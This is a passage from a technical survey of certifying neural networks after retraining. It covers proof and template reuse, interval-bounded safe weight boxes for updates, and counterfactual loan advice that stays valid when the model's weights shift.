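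Reusing a proof would save little time for networks the size of Sphynx's, since one verification takes only about a second. MILP solvers also can't easily reuse their earlier work. Ugare and colleagues started the Gurobi solver from previous solutions and saw an insignificant speedup.

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) transfers a different part of the proof. Its tool, FANC, uses templates, which are sets of activations at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved the right label. To check a new neighbourhood, the verifier computes the possible activations up to that layer. If they all fall inside a template, the label is proved and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. An update changes the later layers, so the template needs a new proof, but that proof can serve many neighbourhoods. On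 quantised and pruned networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than the verifier DeepZ. It covers only certain changes to an image, such as a patch, a rotation or extra brightness, and it works with incomplete verifiers.

More recently, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that careless reuse of templates can make verification slower, because checking a template takes time and may achieve nothing. Their tool automatically chooses which layers get templates and omits templates where they are unlikely to help. It was 1.3 times faster on average than an existing reuse method. For one MNIST network verified with simple interval bounds, the older method saved almost nothing (a speedup of 1.02), while the new one reached 1.40. These experiments appear to concern many questions about the same network, where templates should work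 better than they do across networks.

### Fixing a safe region before the update

If retraining changes only the last layer, and only slightly, the old proof can carry over without further search. Suppose the old proof shows a score of at least 0.5, and the activations entering that layer never have a length above 10. Changing the output weights by a vector of length 0.05 then lowers the score by at most $0.05\times10=0.5$, so the approval stands. Ugare and colleagues prove a general version of this rule that covers each case in the tree.

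Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend the idea to other layers and make it a constraint on training. Around the current weights, they look for the largest box $T$ in which every network meets a requirement:

$$\max_T\;|T|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\theta\in T}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\theta,x_i,y_i)\le\delta$$

$|T|$ measures the size of the box, and $\phi$ could be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes $\delta$ the highest acceptable error rate. Interval propagation gives an upper bound on the inner maximum. The search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy and alternates between widening the intervals and raising the penalty for exceeding the limit. It then certifies the finished box with the true accuracy.

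Updates can use any training method, as long as the final weights stay in the box. If a weight's interval is $[0.9,1.1]$ and training would move it to 1.3, it is set to 1.1. The guarantee depends only on the final weights, so it holds whatever the new data, the random seed or the order of the records. Because this method restricts the weights directly, it doesn't have to compute which weights training could reach, as AGT does.

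The guarantee concerns average performance on future inputs, which the lender can only estimate. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the lender has to subtract about 3.9 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 90% on the examples becomes 86.1%. The lender also can't have used those examples to choose the box.

Most of the lost accuracy is on new tasks, because the best weights for them may lie outside the box. In one experiment, an MNIST network learned two digits, then had to learn two more with its weights confined to a box that protected the first pair. Its accuracy on the second task averaged 20%. The average rose to 73% when the researchers could use some data from that task in advance to decide which weights to give the most room to change. Without such data, the best average was 39%.

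A box's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. The search gained volume by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while weights that the next task needed stayed nearly fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes throughout the search and choose among them later. In deep networks, the early layers may become effectively frozen because small intervals there make the bounds on the output very loose.

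The MNIST network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. For larger models, the certificate covered only the last part. The CIFAR-10 experiment kept most of a ResNet-18 fixed, and the hate-speech detection experiment used a linear classifier trained on the frozen outputs of five language models. Updates inside the box sometimes lowered accuracy slightly on the new hate-speech datasets, and sometimes matched or beat an ordinary method for limiting forgetting. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds instead of 16, and 13 of those 43 seconds were spent computing the box.

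InterContiNet, an earlier method for continual learning, starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the network is accurate enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that its intervals tended to collapse, leaving little room for later tasks, and InterContiNet took 70 seconds on the same two tasks. They did not compare their method with HINT, which generates the intervals with a second network, because they do not consider HINT's guarantee strictly sound.

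The method suits a lender that adds new customers' records better than one that deletes old ones. The box surrounds weights that were trained on the deleted record. Retraining without the record and then clipping the result pulls the network back towards those weights, so part of the record's influence could remain, and this probably does not count as erasure. A limit on average accuracy also allows individual decisions to change, although the lender could instead choose a $\phi$ that counts changed decisions on a list of applicants.

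### Advice that should survive retraining

A lender may also have to make a promise before it knows the next network. For example, a counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what change would get her approved, but she may need months to make it, and the network may be retrained in that time. An explanation that asks for the smallest possible change is especially likely to fail after retraining, because it puts her exactly on the decision boundary.

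The loan network approves an applicant when $w_1\times\text{income}-w_2\times\text{debt}+0.5$ is at least zero, with $w_1=w_2=1$. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.9 scores −0.1. Reducing her debt to 0.8 raises her score to 0, which is just enough for approval, but a retrained network that scored her even slightly lower would reject her.

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* handles this by requiring approval from every network within a chosen distance of the current one. If each weight and the constant may move by up to $r$, the worst case for the applicant is a lower $w_1$, a higher $w_2$ and a lower constant. Her debt $d$ then has to satisfy

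$$(1-r)\times0.3-(1+r)\,d+0.5-r\ge0$$

| Allowed movement $r$ | Highest debt that guarantees approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 |

Allowing for a movement of just 0.05 doubles the debt she has to repay, from 0.1 to 0.2. If $r$ is above about 0.62, no reduction in her debt is enough. For a network with hidden layers, the check is the same as verifying a single input on a hyper-network.

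The guarantee holds only if $r$ is large enough, and the verification does not check this. In the earlier version of this example, one deletion moved both weights from 1 to 2. An applicant who had followed the advice for $r=0.05$ would then score $0.6-1.4+0.5=-0.3$ and be refused again. This is a practical concern, because some weights in the experiments of Marzari and colleagues moved well beyond the assumed limit.

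Most of the explanations in those experiments remained valid anyway, probably because the worst case requires every weight to change at once in the direction that hurts the applicant, while real changes partly cancel out. But even when most explanations remain valid, a particular applicant can't be sure that her advice will.

Sampling retrained networks, as BetaRCE does, avoids choosing $r$ but gives only a probability of approval. For deletions, the lender could instead use the intervals from Sphynx or AGT to look for advice that every network in the box accepts. With AGT's intervals, the advice would hold for every deletion the box covers, provided that the lender retrains as AGT assumes. If the intervals are wide, though, the advice may require more than the applicant can do.
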